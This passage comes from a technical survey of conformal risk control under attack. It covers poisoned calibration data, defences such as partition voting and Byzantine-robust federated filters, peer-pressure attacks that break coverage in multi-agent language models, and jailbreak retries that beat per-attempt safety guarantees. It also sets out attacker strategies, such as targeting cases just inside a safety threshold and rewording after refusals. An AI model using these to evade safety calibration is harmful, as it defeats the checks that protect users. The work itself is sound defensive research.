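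The rule for added accounts is the ordinary rule with a target of α(1 − ε). Barber and colleagues derived this correction for prediction sets in 2023, assuming that a known share of the calibration data comes from an arbitrary other source. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) shows that the correction is sharp for large samples. With any higher target, coverage of the honest cases falls short for some combinations of honest and false data, however many cases the operator collects. An operator who wants a smaller reserve therefore needs to know more about the false accounts than their number.

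### Why over-reporting is harder to undo

The reserves keep honest users' losses down, but they don't prevent the filter from being too strict. If the fifty false accounts each report a loss of 1, they use 50 of the remaining 94 units.

Zhang and colleagues work out the worst cases for prediction intervals. With a target error rate of 10% and 5% false calibration data, under-reporting can lower the coverage of honest cases from 90% to no lower than 89.5%, while over-reporting can raise it to 94.7%. The corrected bound gives the same error rates. As the share of false data approaches 10%, the effect of under-reporting stays bounded, but the intervals can become arbitrarily long. In their simulations and on several real datasets, the intervals lengthened sharply near that point, though more ordinary kinds of bad data mostly did less harm than the theoretical worst case.

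One remedy is to discard the K largest losses at each threshold before adding up the rest. Whatever the colluders report, the trimmed total is never larger than the total for the honest users alone, so over-reporting cannot make the threshold stricter than the honest data alone would make it.

However, the discarded losses may be genuine. If the colluders report no large losses, the fifty largest losses belong to honest users and may total 50 units. The trimmed total can then be 94 when the honest total is 144, and the honest users' expected loss can reach 0.153. To restore the guarantee, the operator would have to count every discarded loss as B. No discarded loss was larger than B, so this is at least as conservative as keeping them all. Unless the operator can check which reports are true, trimming makes the system more useful only by giving up some safety.

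Suppose the recommender's 8 units of unfiltered loss come from 160 people who would each flag one video in a list of 20. Discarding the 40 largest losses would remove 2 of the 8 units without any filtering. That is a quarter of the total, as much as the operator wanted the filter to remove.

Limiting each user's influence seems a better compromise. If the operator caps each loss at 0.05, a user who flags ten videos in a list counts the same as a user who flags one. B falls from 1 to 0.05, which raises the budget in this example from 5 to 5.95 units. Forty colluders with a loss of 0.10 now use 2 units instead of 4, so the filter has to remove about half of the honest users' unwanted videos, compared with 87% before. But the guarantee then covers only the capped loss. A viewer with five unwanted videos in one list counts the same as a viewer with one, although the filter should arguably help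 the viewer with five the most.

### Searching for the worst original data

The published defences are mostly for prediction sets, which use a 0/1 loss. They come with certificates, which are proofs that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of harm.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) assumes that an attacker has changed at most k calibration records, either by replacing labels or by shifting inputs within a fixed distance. The method considers every data set that differs from the observed data by such changes and uses the most cautious threshold that any of them would produce. The original data must be one of these data sets, so the chosen threshold is at least as cautious as the one the original data would give, and coverage stays at or above 1 − α. A standard solver for mixed-integer programs finds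 the threshold in a few minutes.

A test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had a coverage target of 90%. One maliciously changed label cut the ordinary method's coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two cut it to 85.9%. The robust method kept coverage at 90.0% and 90.1%, while its average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 for one change and 1.62 for two. The ordinary method's drop looks too large for the 100 to 150 calibration cases that the paper describes, because one altered record moves the threshold by one rank, which should lower coverage by less than a percentage point. This test presumably used fewer cases. Protection against altered inputs enlarged the sets only slightly when the changes were small and few, but the average set grew to 7.32 of the ten labels when the attacker could shift every calibration image by a larger distance.

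The same idea applies to general losses. The reserve of (K + 1)B is its crudest form because it assumes that a changed record may hide the maximum loss. If the operator knows that tampering is more limited, it can calculate the largest true loss consistent with what it sees for each record and subtract the recorded loss. The sum of the K largest differences can then replace KB. For example, if an attacker could delete only one flag from a list of 20, each difference would be 0.05, and fifty altered records would require a reserve of 2.5 units instead of 50.

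For flags, this takes only sorting and adding. It is much harder if the attacker changes images or text, because the operator then needs to know the model's highest loss over all nearby inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that computing this worst-case loss for every calibration point is itself a certification problem.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who can insert and delete records as well as change labels. They certify that the attacker cannot remove any label from a particular prediction set, or cannot add any to it, whereas the usual guarantee concerns average coverage.

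One method splits the calibration data into parts by hashing each record's content, so adding or deleting a record affects only one part. It calibrates a separate threshold on each part and uses each threshold to build a prediction set. The final set contains the labels that appear in enough of these sets, with the required number calculated from a binomial distribution. If a label appears in more sets than required, an attacker has to poison more than one part to remove it.

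The main test on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 calibration images divided into 22 parts. Coverage was 90.2%, and the average set held 0.94 labels. Over 93% of the sets were provably safe from losing a label when the attacker poisoned four records, and over 87% were provably safe from gaining one when the attacker poisoned 15. The binomial rule requires a label to get at least 18 of the 22 votes, so even a unanimous label is dropped if it loses five. Protection against removal therefore cannot extend beyond four poisoned records, which are 0.4% of the calibration set. That is smaller than the collectives in most of the KuaiRand simulations.

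Scholten and Günnemann also defend against poisoned training data, by training 100 classifiers on separate parts of it and counting their votes. Poisoned training data is harder to defend against because one bad record can affect both the calibration scores and the test score. With four poisoned training records, they could certify only 34% of the sets against the removal of labels, and the average set grew to 3.18 labels.

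The proof that the vote preserves 90% coverage on clean data has a gap. It treats the votes as independent because each part has its own calibration data, but all the parts vote on the same test case. If that case is unusual, most of them will miss its true label together. With 22 parts of nine cases each, the smallest size the method allows at this target, each part covers the true label 90% of the time but the vote covers it only about 84% of the time. The parts in the experiment had about 45 cases each, which brings the thresholds closer together, so the measured coverage of 90.2% doesn't contradict this result. The gap matters for an operator who makes the parts as small as possible to gain robustness.

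A weaker guarantee requires no independence and works for general losses. Suppose the operator calibrates a threshold on each part and deploys the median of these thresholds. At least half of the parts have a threshold no stricter than the median, and the loss at the median is no larger than the loss at any of their thresholds. The loss at the median is therefore at most twice the average loss across the parts, so its expectation is at most 2α. Calibrating each part to α/2 lowers this bound to α.

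If an attacker controls K of the k parts, the factor of 2 becomes 2k/(k − 2K), or about 3.1 for four parts out of 22. Unlike the reserves, the median also limits the effect of over-reporters, who cannot push it beyond the strictest threshold from a clean part. But the median only works if the attacker controls fewer than half of the parts. Forty colluders scattered among 4,000 users could affect 40 parts, so the operator would need more than 80 parts, with very little data in each.

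Later work uses the same basic design. Zhang and colleagues describe EnCP, which Yang and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2026, as another partition-and-vote defence against a limited number of poisoned training or calibration samples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains much tighter certificates by using information about each classifier in the vote. With robust classifiers, a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. That result is for training labels, but if it also held for calibration, it would ease the shortage of data in each part.

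### When whole organisations may be dishonest

Sometimes the calibration data comes from organisations, such as hospitals, that each hold many cases and share only summaries of them. Kang, Lin and colleagues study this federated setting in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024). "Byzantine" means that a dishonest participant, or client, may send anything. Kang, Lin and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that the server knows how many cases each client has.

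In Rob-FCP, each client sends a histogram of its scores. The server computes each histogram's average distance to its nearest neighbours, using one fewer neighbour than there are honest clients. It then discards the clients with the largest average distances and computes the threshold from the rest. To avoid removal, a malicious client has to send a histogram close to the honest ones, which limits the damage it can do.

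The experiments used three standard image datasets and two medical ones, with 40% malicious clients and a target coverage of 90%. When the malicious clients under-reported, coverage without the filter fell to between 80.5% and 83.7%. The corrected bound gives a similar figure, since an error rate of 0.10 divided by an honest share of 0.6 is 0.167, or 83.3% coverage. When the malicious clients over-reported, every prediction set contained every possible label. With the filter, coverage stayed between 89.2% and 90.4% under both attacks.

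The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows coverage to miss its target by several terms, one of which is

(cases held by malicious clients × σ) / (cases held by the smallest honest client × (1 − τ)),

where σ measures how much the honest clients' expected histograms differ and τ is the ratio of malicious to honest clients. Take ten hospitals of equal size, four of them malicious. The term is then 12σ, so the bound is empty if σ is as small as 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 2). Kang and colleagues write that coverage approaches the target once the honest clients have enough data. This is true if the malicious clients' data stays the same size, but if every hospital's data grows at the same rate, the term doesn't shrink.

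The server may not know how many clients are malicious. Kang and colleagues estimate the number by fitting a normal distribution to the histograms that look honest and checking how well the rest fit it. The estimate was close to the truth in their tests, and according to their theory it is reliable when the malicious histograms lie far from the honest ones. If the estimate is too high, the server discards honest clients. A hospital with unusually sick patients would likely be among them, and its patients would then depend on a threshold calibrated without its data.

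Clients could send their average loss at a range of thresholds instead of a histogram. This would extend the filter to general losses, though Kang and colleagues prove their bound only for coverage. The filter doesn't extend to individual users, because a viewer contributes only a single loss curve and not a distribution of scores that can be compared with others, as a hospital does.

Two successors appeared in 2026. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* combines a histogram filter with training in which clients share only part of their model updates. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* addresses the problem in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers from documents it looks up.

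### How could an operator justify a cap?

All of these defences need a limit on the number of bad records or clients. A platform with open registration has to enforce that limit through how it admits people to the calibration set.

The most basic measure is to count one loss per verified person. If the platform treats every viewing session as a case, a single busy account can supply dozens of cases. Verification makes false accounts more expensive but doesn't exclude hired participants. De Toni and colleagues point out that these participants are harder for a platform to detect because they are real users.

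The platform can also leave recently opened accounts out of the calibration set, so that a group cannot influence calibration by registering in bulk just beforehand. But newcomers may flag different videos from long-standing users, and the guarantee would then cover only users with older accounts. For this reason, De Toni and colleagues argue that a platform has to calibrate on its full user population and should expect adversarial users in the calibration set by default.

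With random sampling, the operator can use a limit on the share of false accounts instead of their count. Suppose that at most 2% of eligible accounts are false and that nobody can change their reports after the draw. The operator runs the ordinary rule with a target of 0.098, which gives a budget of 97. The next randomly drawn account then has an expected loss of at most 0.098. That account is honest with probability at least 0.98, and false accounts cannot have negative losses, so an honest user's expected loss is at most 0.098/0.98 = 0.10.

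An audit could support the 2% figure or supply a count directly. If the operator investigates 100 randomly chosen accounts out of 999 and finds no false ones, it can be 95% confident that the whole set contains fewer than about 30. The sample has to be random because investigating only the people who flag the most would miss silent colluders, whom the reserve is meant to protect against.

Setting the cap too low does little harm if the threat is added accounts. If the operator allows for 30 added accounts and there are really 100, the honest users' expected loss is still at most 0.108. With altered records, the same error could raise that loss to 0.17. An operator that is unsure of the number should therefore put most of its effort into making stored records hard to change.

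Audits can reverse over-reporting only where someone can check the loss. A second doctor can re-examine a scan and correct a false label, but no auditor can tell whether a viewer really disliked a video. The router between two language models avoids this problem because its loss comes from the Guardian's scores, not from users' reports. Users can influence its calibration only through the questions they ask.

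## What can attackers do once the threshold is fixed?

Even if every calibration case is genuine and every recorded loss is correct, an attacker can wait until the operator has deployed λ̂ and then choose what to send. A case chosen because the system handles it badly is not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### The cost of a small share of hostile traffic

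Let a share q of the test cases come from attackers and the rest from honest users. An honest case still has an expected loss of at most α, because the attackers have changed neither the threshold nor the honest users. A hostile case can have a loss as high as B. The expected loss over all traffic can therefore reach

(1 − q)α + qB.

With α = 0.05, q = 0.01 and B = 1, this is 0.0495 + 0.01 = 0.0595, so if 1% of traffic is hostile, the total risk can rise by nearly a fifth. False reports in the calibration set have a much smaller effect. If 1% of the calibration cases came from silent colluders, honest users' expected loss would rise only from 0.0500 to 0.0505.

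To keep the total at α, the operator must calibrate honest traffic to a lower target, (α − qB)/(1 − q). In the example this is 0.04/0.99, or about 0.040. The table shows how fast the target falls when α = 0.05, B = 1 and n = 999.

| Hostile share q | Total risk without an adjustment | Target for honest traffic | Risk budget at that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 0.0595 | 0.0404 | 39.4 |
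| 0.02 | 0.0690 | 0.0306 | 29.6 |
| 0.04 | 0.0880 | 0.0104 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0 | none |

Once qB reaches α, hostile cases alone can produce all the loss the operator will tolerate. This leaves no room for loss from honest users, so the rule stays at λmax whatever the calibration data. An operator with a target of 0.05 reaches this point at 5% hostile traffic, and one with a target of 0.01 at 1%. The adjustment leaves honest users worse off, since the formula assumes that a stricter threshold does not reduce the attackers' loss. This assumption is often too pessimistic. For example, a recommender at λmax shows an attacker the same safe repeats as everyone else.

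Attackers' share of requests matters, not their share of accounts. If 1% of accounts are hostile and each sends ten times as many requests as an honest account, they produce about 9% of the traffic. Limiting requests per account therefore reduces hostile traffic more than spending the same effort on finding a few more fake accounts.

Whether the operator should count hostile cases depends on who is harmed. A viewer who tricks a platform into showing him videos he dislikes harms only himself, so the platform could reasonably leave him out of the average loss. But if the loss measures whether a language model gave someone instructions for a weapon, the hostile cases matter most.

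An attacker may also be able to corrupt other people's requests, for example by planting text in a document that an honest user asks about. This is slightly worse for the operator than adding new requests, because the attacker can pick requests that would have had no loss and raise their loss to B. The total can then reach α + qB, or 0.0600 in the example.

### A bound for any change in the test cases

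The same reasoning covers every kind of change, hostile or not. Let the calibration cases be independent draws from a distribution P and let the test case come from another distribution P′. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

TV(P, P′) = sup over events A of |P(A) − P′(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same case. If 1% of the test traffic has a form that never occurs in the calibration data and the rest is unchanged, the distance is 0.01. When losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss satisfies

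E[loss on the test case] ≤ α + B·TV(P, P′).

1. Hold the calibration set fixed. The threshold λ̂ is then a fixed number, and the loss at λ̂ depends only on the test case.

2. The expected loss equals the probability that the loss exceeds t, added up over all t from 0 to B. Moving from P to P′ changes each of these probabilities by at most TV(P, P′), so it changes the expected loss by at most B·TV(P, P′).

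3. Average over calibration sets. Under P the expected loss is at most α by the ordinary guarantee, and the extra term carries over.

If an attacker sees λ̂ before choosing an input, P′ depends on the calibration set. Step 2 still works for each calibration set separately, and the bound then contains the distance averaged over calibration sets. An operator can rarely measure the distance between two distributions of images or texts. However, a cap on the share of hostile traffic also caps the distance, because replacing a share q of the cases moves the distribution by at most q.

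*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) states step 2 as a lemma. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves the one-term bound for a language model that may decline to answer. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) has the equivalent result for coverage, that shifting the test distribution by a distance of at most ρ lowers coverage by at most ρ.

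The bound in the original work is much weaker. Proposition 4 of Angelopoulos and colleagues adds up one distance for every calibration case:

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + B·(TV(Z₁, Zₙ₊₁) + … + TV(Zₙ, Zₙ₊₁)),

where Zᵢ is case i and each term compares its distribution with that of the test case. The published version keeps this sum, without dividing by n. With 999 calibration cases and a distance of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 9.99, which says nothing about a loss that cannot exceed 1. The sum comes from the proof, which replaces all n calibration cases with draws from the test distribution and pays for each replacement. When the calibration cases share one distribution, it is enough to replace the test case. The proposition also speaks of any sequence of random variables, but adding up the distances in this way requires the cases to be independent. An attacker who reads the threshold before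 acting breaks that condition.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, found a better way to handle calibration data that itself drifts. They give each calibration case a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data. Farinhas and colleagues extended this from coverage to general losses. For losses between 0 and B, their bound is

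α + B·(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with case i and the test case swapped. This is an average instead of a sum, so it does not grow with n. It also allows dependence between cases, which the one-term bound does not.

When the calibration data are clean and only the test case is hostile, the bound's penalty for the shift is about twice as large as necessary. Swapping the test case with a calibration case changes two positions at once, and Barber and colleagues show that for independent cases dᵢ is at most 2·TV − TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two cases' distributions. With equal weights and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 0.0699, compared with 0.0600 from the one-term argument.

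Changing the weights doesn't help here either. Weights are useful when some calibration cases resemble the test case more than others, as recent electricity readings resemble tomorrow's more than old ones do. If all the calibration cases come from the same honest population, they are all equally far from the attack. The operator could only shrink every weight, which increases the term the rule adds for the unseen case. To halve the extra term, the weights would have to add up to 1. The term for the unseen case would then be B/2, and the system would run at λmax for any reasonable target.

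Total variation can also greatly overstate the danger, because it counts differences that have no effect on the loss. Two sets of prompts in different languages are at distance 1 even if the model handles both equally well. Chen and Li therefore first give a sharper bound, in which the extra term is the largest increase in the probability of submitting a wrong answer at any one threshold. For general losses, the term is the largest increase in expected loss at any one threshold.

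In one of Chen and Li's experiments, this increase was substantial without any attacker. A small language model solved mathematics problems under a limit on output length and withheld an answer if its uncertainty score was too high. The target was to submit wrong answers on at most 6.5% of problems. Cutoffs calibrated on one problem set, DAPO, let through every valid answer on another, Omni-MATH. The model submitted wrong answers on 9.8% of the Omni-MATH problems at the shorter length limit and 12.8% at the longer one. Recalibrating on Omni-MATH reduced these rates to 3.7% and 5.8%.

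*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested hostile orderings of existing medical and school mathematics questions. It sorted the questions by the model's score and rearranged them into 160 adversarial streams, ten for each of 16 settings. Standard conformal risk control exceeded its risk limit in 36 streams across four settings, and the highest final risk in any setting was 14.6%. The method did not act on any question in nine settings, so it exceeded the limit in four of the seven settings where it acted.

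### Why a known shift can be reweighted and an attack usually cannot

The operator can correct for predictable changes in the test cases. Suppose a router between two language models receives 10% tax questions during calibration and 20% in the weeks before a filing deadline. At some threshold, its average loss is 0.30 on tax questions and 0.02 on everything else. The calibration average is 0.048, which meets a target of 0.05 if we ignore the small term that conformal risk control adds for the unseen case. Before the deadline, the average would rise to 0.076, which is above the target.

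This is a covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the loss on a given kind of input does not. The operator can correct it by counting each tax question twice and every other question 0.89 times, because these are the ratios of the new frequencies to the old ones. The weighted calibration average is then 0.076, and the rule raises the threshold. In general, the weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of input x at test time divided by its probability during calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the threshold

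λ̂(x) = inf{ λ : (w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)B) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) ≤ α }

and prove that it keeps the expected test loss at or below α. The proof is the original one, except that each case is now the test case with a probability proportional to its weight instead of with equal probability.

The calculation adds w(x)B for the unseen case, so inputs that have become much more common get a stricter threshold. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000, B = 1 and α = 0.05, any input with a weight above about 53 gets λmax, because the operator has seen too few such inputs to justify a looser threshold.

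Aldirawi and colleagues extend the same idea to non-monotone losses when the likelihood ratio is known and bounded. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) also extends it, giving a guarantee that stays valid as calibration data accumulates, with a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. Both assume the ratio is given. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating it by training a classifier to distinguish unlabelled test inputs from calibration inputs.

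Reweighting the calibration data can work against an attack that doesn't change. If thousands of people paste the same published jailbreak prompt (a text written to get around a model's safety training), the operator can measure how common it has become. But the calibration set must contain some examples of it. If the prompt had probability zero during calibration, the ratio of its deployment probability to its calibration probability is infinite, and the operator cannot learn how the system behaves on it by reweighting honest cases.

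The likelihood ratio also has to describe the traffic that arrives after the operator has set the weights, and an attacker who notices that one kind of input gets more weight can switch to another. A determined attacker therefore violates the conditions for both likelihood-ratio weighting and fixed weights. According to Barber and colleagues, likelihood-ratio weighting needs the ratio to be known or well approximated, while their own fixed weights allow for unknown changes as long as these are small.

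ReCIRC, a method by Marcondes e Resende and colleagues, avoids the ratio by estimating how the risk at each input depends on the threshold. If the risk is within the bound at every input, it is within the bound for any mix of inputs, including one an attacker picks. But the estimates can be too low, and the deployed risk can then exceed the bound by as much as the largest underestimate at any input. An attacker would look for the input with that largest underestimate, which probably lies where calibration data is scarce. The result also requires that the relation between inputs and correct outcomes stays the same, so it covers people who select hard questions but not people who interfere with how the system answers them.

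### Peer pressure as an attack

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) studies this kind of interference in language models that read each other's answers before giving their own. The operator calibrates each model while it answers alone, and the attacker then controls what the other participants appear to say.

The main tests used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The researchers used ordinary conformal prediction with a threshold τ and scored each answer as one minus the probability the model gave it.

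After calibration, Hu and Su showed each model the same question again, followed by six invented opinions from named peers, such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)." In one condition, all six peers named the same wrong answer. In others, they all named the right answer, or disagreed. In another version, one of the six was a supervisor or a committee chair. The researchers averaged the results over 2,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves.

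With a target of 90%, coverage was 90.0% when the models answered alone and 73.9% when all the peers were wrong. Adding an authority figure made little difference. When the peers disagreed or were all correct, coverage was about 94%, so the presence of other speakers alone did not reduce coverage. With a target of 95%, wrong peers reduced coverage to 86.4%. With a target of 99%, wrong peers had no effect, but the prediction sets were so large that they excluded almost nothing. In a broader test with six models and seven types of task, coverage at the 90% target fell to 69.8%.

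Individual models differed widely from these averages. When each model had its own threshold, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. Confidence did not explain the differences. Gemma and Qwen gave the right answer nearly the same probability when alone, about 0.75, but wrong peers lowered it by 0.15 for Gemma and by 0.75 for Qwen. The most confident model tested, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, had only 63% coverage under pressure. The share of answers a model changed under pressure predicted its coverage better than its confidence or accuracy did, although a ranking of six models is weak evidence. An operator choosing between models can measure this share before deployment.

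Hu and Su account for the lost coverage with an identity. Let s₀ be the right answer's score when the model is alone and s₁ its score on the same question under pressure. Then

coverage lost = P(s₀ ≤ τ < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ τ < s₀).

The first probability is the share of questions whose right answer drops out of the set, and the second is the share whose right answer enters it. In one run, 19.8% dropped out and 3.2% entered, for a net loss of 16.6 percentage points. The identity is true of any two sets of scores, so it doesn't explain why pressure changes the models' scores, but it does show which changes matter to an attacker. Lowering the right answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't remove it from the set if the threshold admits both values, while a slight drop is enough to remove an answer that was barely in the set. The total variation bound counts all such changes, including the harmless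 ones, so it can be far above the actual loss.

Reweighting cannot fix this, because the questions are the same in calibration and deployment, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the weighted rule is identical to the ordinary one. This reasoning treats only the question as the input. An operator could include the peers' messages, which would make the attack a covariate shift, but Hu and Su reply that the attacker chooses the messages and can change them after seeing any estimate. In their set-up, the operator also has no peer messages to reweight, because calibration uses models answering alone.

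An operator of a real multi-agent system might well calibrate with ordinary peers present. Hu and Su did not test this, but it would probably not help much. Disagreeing or correct peers raised coverage above the target, so calibrating with them would give a tighter threshold and leave more answers close to it. Calibrating under attack did restore 90.0% coverage, but it produced larger sets and requires knowing the attack in advance.

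### Attacking the cases near the threshold

An attacker with limited resources can focus on questions where the right answer is only just inside the set, because these are the most vulnerable. Effort is wasted on questions the system already gets wrong and on those where the right answer is far inside the set.

To measure this, Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into a single predictor. They ranked the questions by the probability this predictor assigned to the right answer without pressure. The calibrated threshold falls at about the tenth percentile of this ranking.

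| Percentile of confidence without pressure | Coverage without pressure | Coverage with wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 (below the threshold) | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| 10–20 (just above it) | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| 20–40 | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| 40–70 | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| 70–100 | 100.0% | 97.3% |

In the band just above the threshold, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, while coverage over all questions fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. Coverage rose below the threshold, where the predictor already gave a wrong answer high probability. Pressure towards another wrong answer sometimes moved a little of that probability to the right one.

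The exact figure for the band is uncertain because the band held only about 15 questions in each test half. This part of the study had 1,200 question-model pairs, which gave the combined predictor 300 questions, or 150 per test half. Across the random splits, the standard deviation of coverage in the band was about 20 points both with and without pressure. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, since all four models lost coverage in their own bands. Gemma's coverage in its band fell from 87% to 71%, even though its overall coverage stayed at 90%.

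Ranking questions by the probability of the right answer requires the answer key, which an attacker may not have. Hu and Su therefore simulated three attackers without it, each of whom chose 10% of the questions:

- An attacker who sent clean queries first and chose the questions with the lowest reported confidence cut their coverage from 92.2% to 51.9%.
- An attacker who saw only the prediction sets and chose the largest ones cut coverage by 37.9 points.
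- An attacker who never queried the system, and ranked the questions with an outside model, cut it by 36.4 points.

Choosing 10% of the questions at random caused a loss of 14.3 points. Choosing the same share carefully caused between two and three times that loss, and even an attacker with no access to the system could cause most of the larger loss.

The operator's overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. If an attacker raises the loss on a share q of the cases by an amount d, the average loss rises by qd, here 0.10 × 0.40, or about four points. The α + qB bound allows a rise of ten points, so the attackers achieved less than half of the worst case.

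An operator's ability to notice a four-point drop in coverage depends on how many answers it can check. With 1,000 checked answers, the standard error of a 90% coverage estimate is just under one point, so the drop would stand out. With 100, the standard error is three points, and the drop could easily be chance. An attacker who chose 1% of the questions instead would move the average by 0.4 points, and detecting that reliably would take over 20,000 checked answers. Most deployed systems don't have that many, because checking an answer requires knowing the right one.

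Without the attack, coverage in this band was within three points of the target, so the failure came from the attack rather than from the uneven coverage that a marginal guarantee usually allows. Separate guarantees for each group would help only if the operator could define the groups before the attacker chose them.

### Repeated attempts

People who want a harmful answer from a language model usually try again after a refusal. The guarantee bounds the expected loss of one case, so the expected total loss can grow with the number of attempts. With α = 0.01 and a loss of 1 for each harmful answer, the guarantee allows harmful answers at a rate of 1%. At that rate, 100 attempts produce one harmful answer on average. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

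To bring that probability down to 1%, the operator would need a target of about 0.0001 per attempt. Even with 9,999 calibration cases, the operator could meet that target only if none of them failed.

The expected number of harmful answers in 100 attempts doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, but the probability of getting at least one does. Suppose every prompt has an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time someone sends it. A user who sends one prompt 100 times then has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If instead 1% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the others never do, a user who picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance. Both systems have an average risk of 0.01, and calibration with one answer per prompt cannot distinguish them.

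The ordering is reversed for an attacker who chooses prompts. In the second system, anyone who finds one of the bad prompts succeeds every time and can share it. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewords the request until the model starts to comply is never drawing from the honest distribution, so the figure of 0.01 does not limit the chance of success after 100 attempts, or even after one.

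### How many answers before an unsafe one?

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to bound T, the number of answers that a model generates for a given prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. The method computes a lower bound L̂ for each prompt such that T ≥ L̂ for, say, 90% of new prompts. An operator could use the bound to limit how often a user may regenerate an answer, or to send prompts with a low bound to stricter checks.

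In the simplest case, each answer is unsafe with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is one in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that the first 105 answers are all safe. But the operator doesn't know p, and for a well-behaved model it may be one in a million. Even a thousand samples would then usually contain no unsafe answer, and the operator would learn only that T, the number of answers up to and including the first unsafe one, is more than a thousand.

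Survival analysis deals with the same difficulty in medicine, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. Davidov and colleagues adapt its methods as follows:

1. They train a model to estimate quantiles of T for each prompt, for example the number of answers within which there is a 5% chance of an unsafe one.

2. For each calibration prompt, they decide in advance how many answers to generate. Either they sample up to an estimated quantile, with a fixed cap, or they skip the prompt. A random draw decides which, and the probabilities make the best use of a fixed total number of samples.

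3. They give each sampled prompt a weight of one divided by its probability of being sampled, so that the sampled prompts also represent the skipped ones.

4. They use the highest quantile level up to which the weighted share of prompts that fail too early stays at or below 10%.

The operator may choose the number of samples based on the prompt but not on the answers. If the operator stopped sampling early whenever the answers looked harmless, the weights would no longer correct for the missing data.

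In the main experiment, a small Llama model completed sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences cut in half. The researchers generated about 30 million completions and labelled them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Their method stayed close to 90% coverage with little variation between runs. A simpler way of allocating the samples gave invalid bounds when there were few samples, and the uncalibrated model was too cautious.

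The formal guarantee is looser than these results. With probability 1 − δ over the data, coverage is at least 90% minus √((2γ² + 5)·log(1/δ)/m), where m is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. With about 19,900 calibration prompts and δ = 0.1, the subtracted term is 3 percentage points if γ is 1. If the cap on answers per prompt is ten times the average number of samples, γ is 10 and the term is 15 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage falls to 75%.

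The theorem allows any dependence between the answers to one prompt, which is an advantage over the calculation with 0.99¹⁰⁰. T is well defined even if an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal. But the prompts, together with their values of T, must be independent draws from one distribution. To cover a rewriting attack, the operator would have to run that attack on the calibration prompts. A better attack shortens T for the same starting prompt, so the old bound no longer applies. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that even ordinary changes in what users ask could undermine the method, and that the guarantee need not hold for prompts selected because their bounds are high or low.

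A limit based on these bounds also applies to each prompt separately. With 90% coverage, up to a tenth of prompts can produce an unsafe answer before reaching their limit. A user who draws 20 unrelated prompts at random and uses each up to its limit could therefore have an 88% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. An attacker who can recognise the vulnerable prompts needs to use only one of them.

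## Can the threshold be calibrated against attacks?

An operator that expects attacks can account for them in the calibration losses, either by working out the worst an attacker could do to each honest case or by collecting real attacks and calibrating on those.

### The worst loss for each case

Suppose an attacker can alter an input only within a limit. For images the limit is usually a distance r, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. Write 𝓑(xᵢ) for all the permitted versions of input xᵢ, and yᵢ for its correct answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each calibration loss with its supremum over these versions,

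L̃ᵢ(λ) = sup{ L(x̃, yᵢ, λ) : x̃ in 𝓑(xᵢ) },

and then run the ordinary rule. Their Proposition 7 states that E[L̃ₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α. To prove it, we only need to check that the new loss curves meet the conditions of the ordinary theorem.

1. *No curve rises.* A larger λ doesn't increase the loss of any version of the input, so it cannot increase the largest of these losses.

2. *Each curve is right-continuous.* Pick a version whose loss at λ is almost the worst. Its own curve is right-continuous, so its loss is still almost as high just to the right of λ, and by step 1 the worst loss there is no higher than at λ. (The paper says that any supremum of right-continuous functions is right-continuous. That is false in general, but it holds for curves that never rise.)

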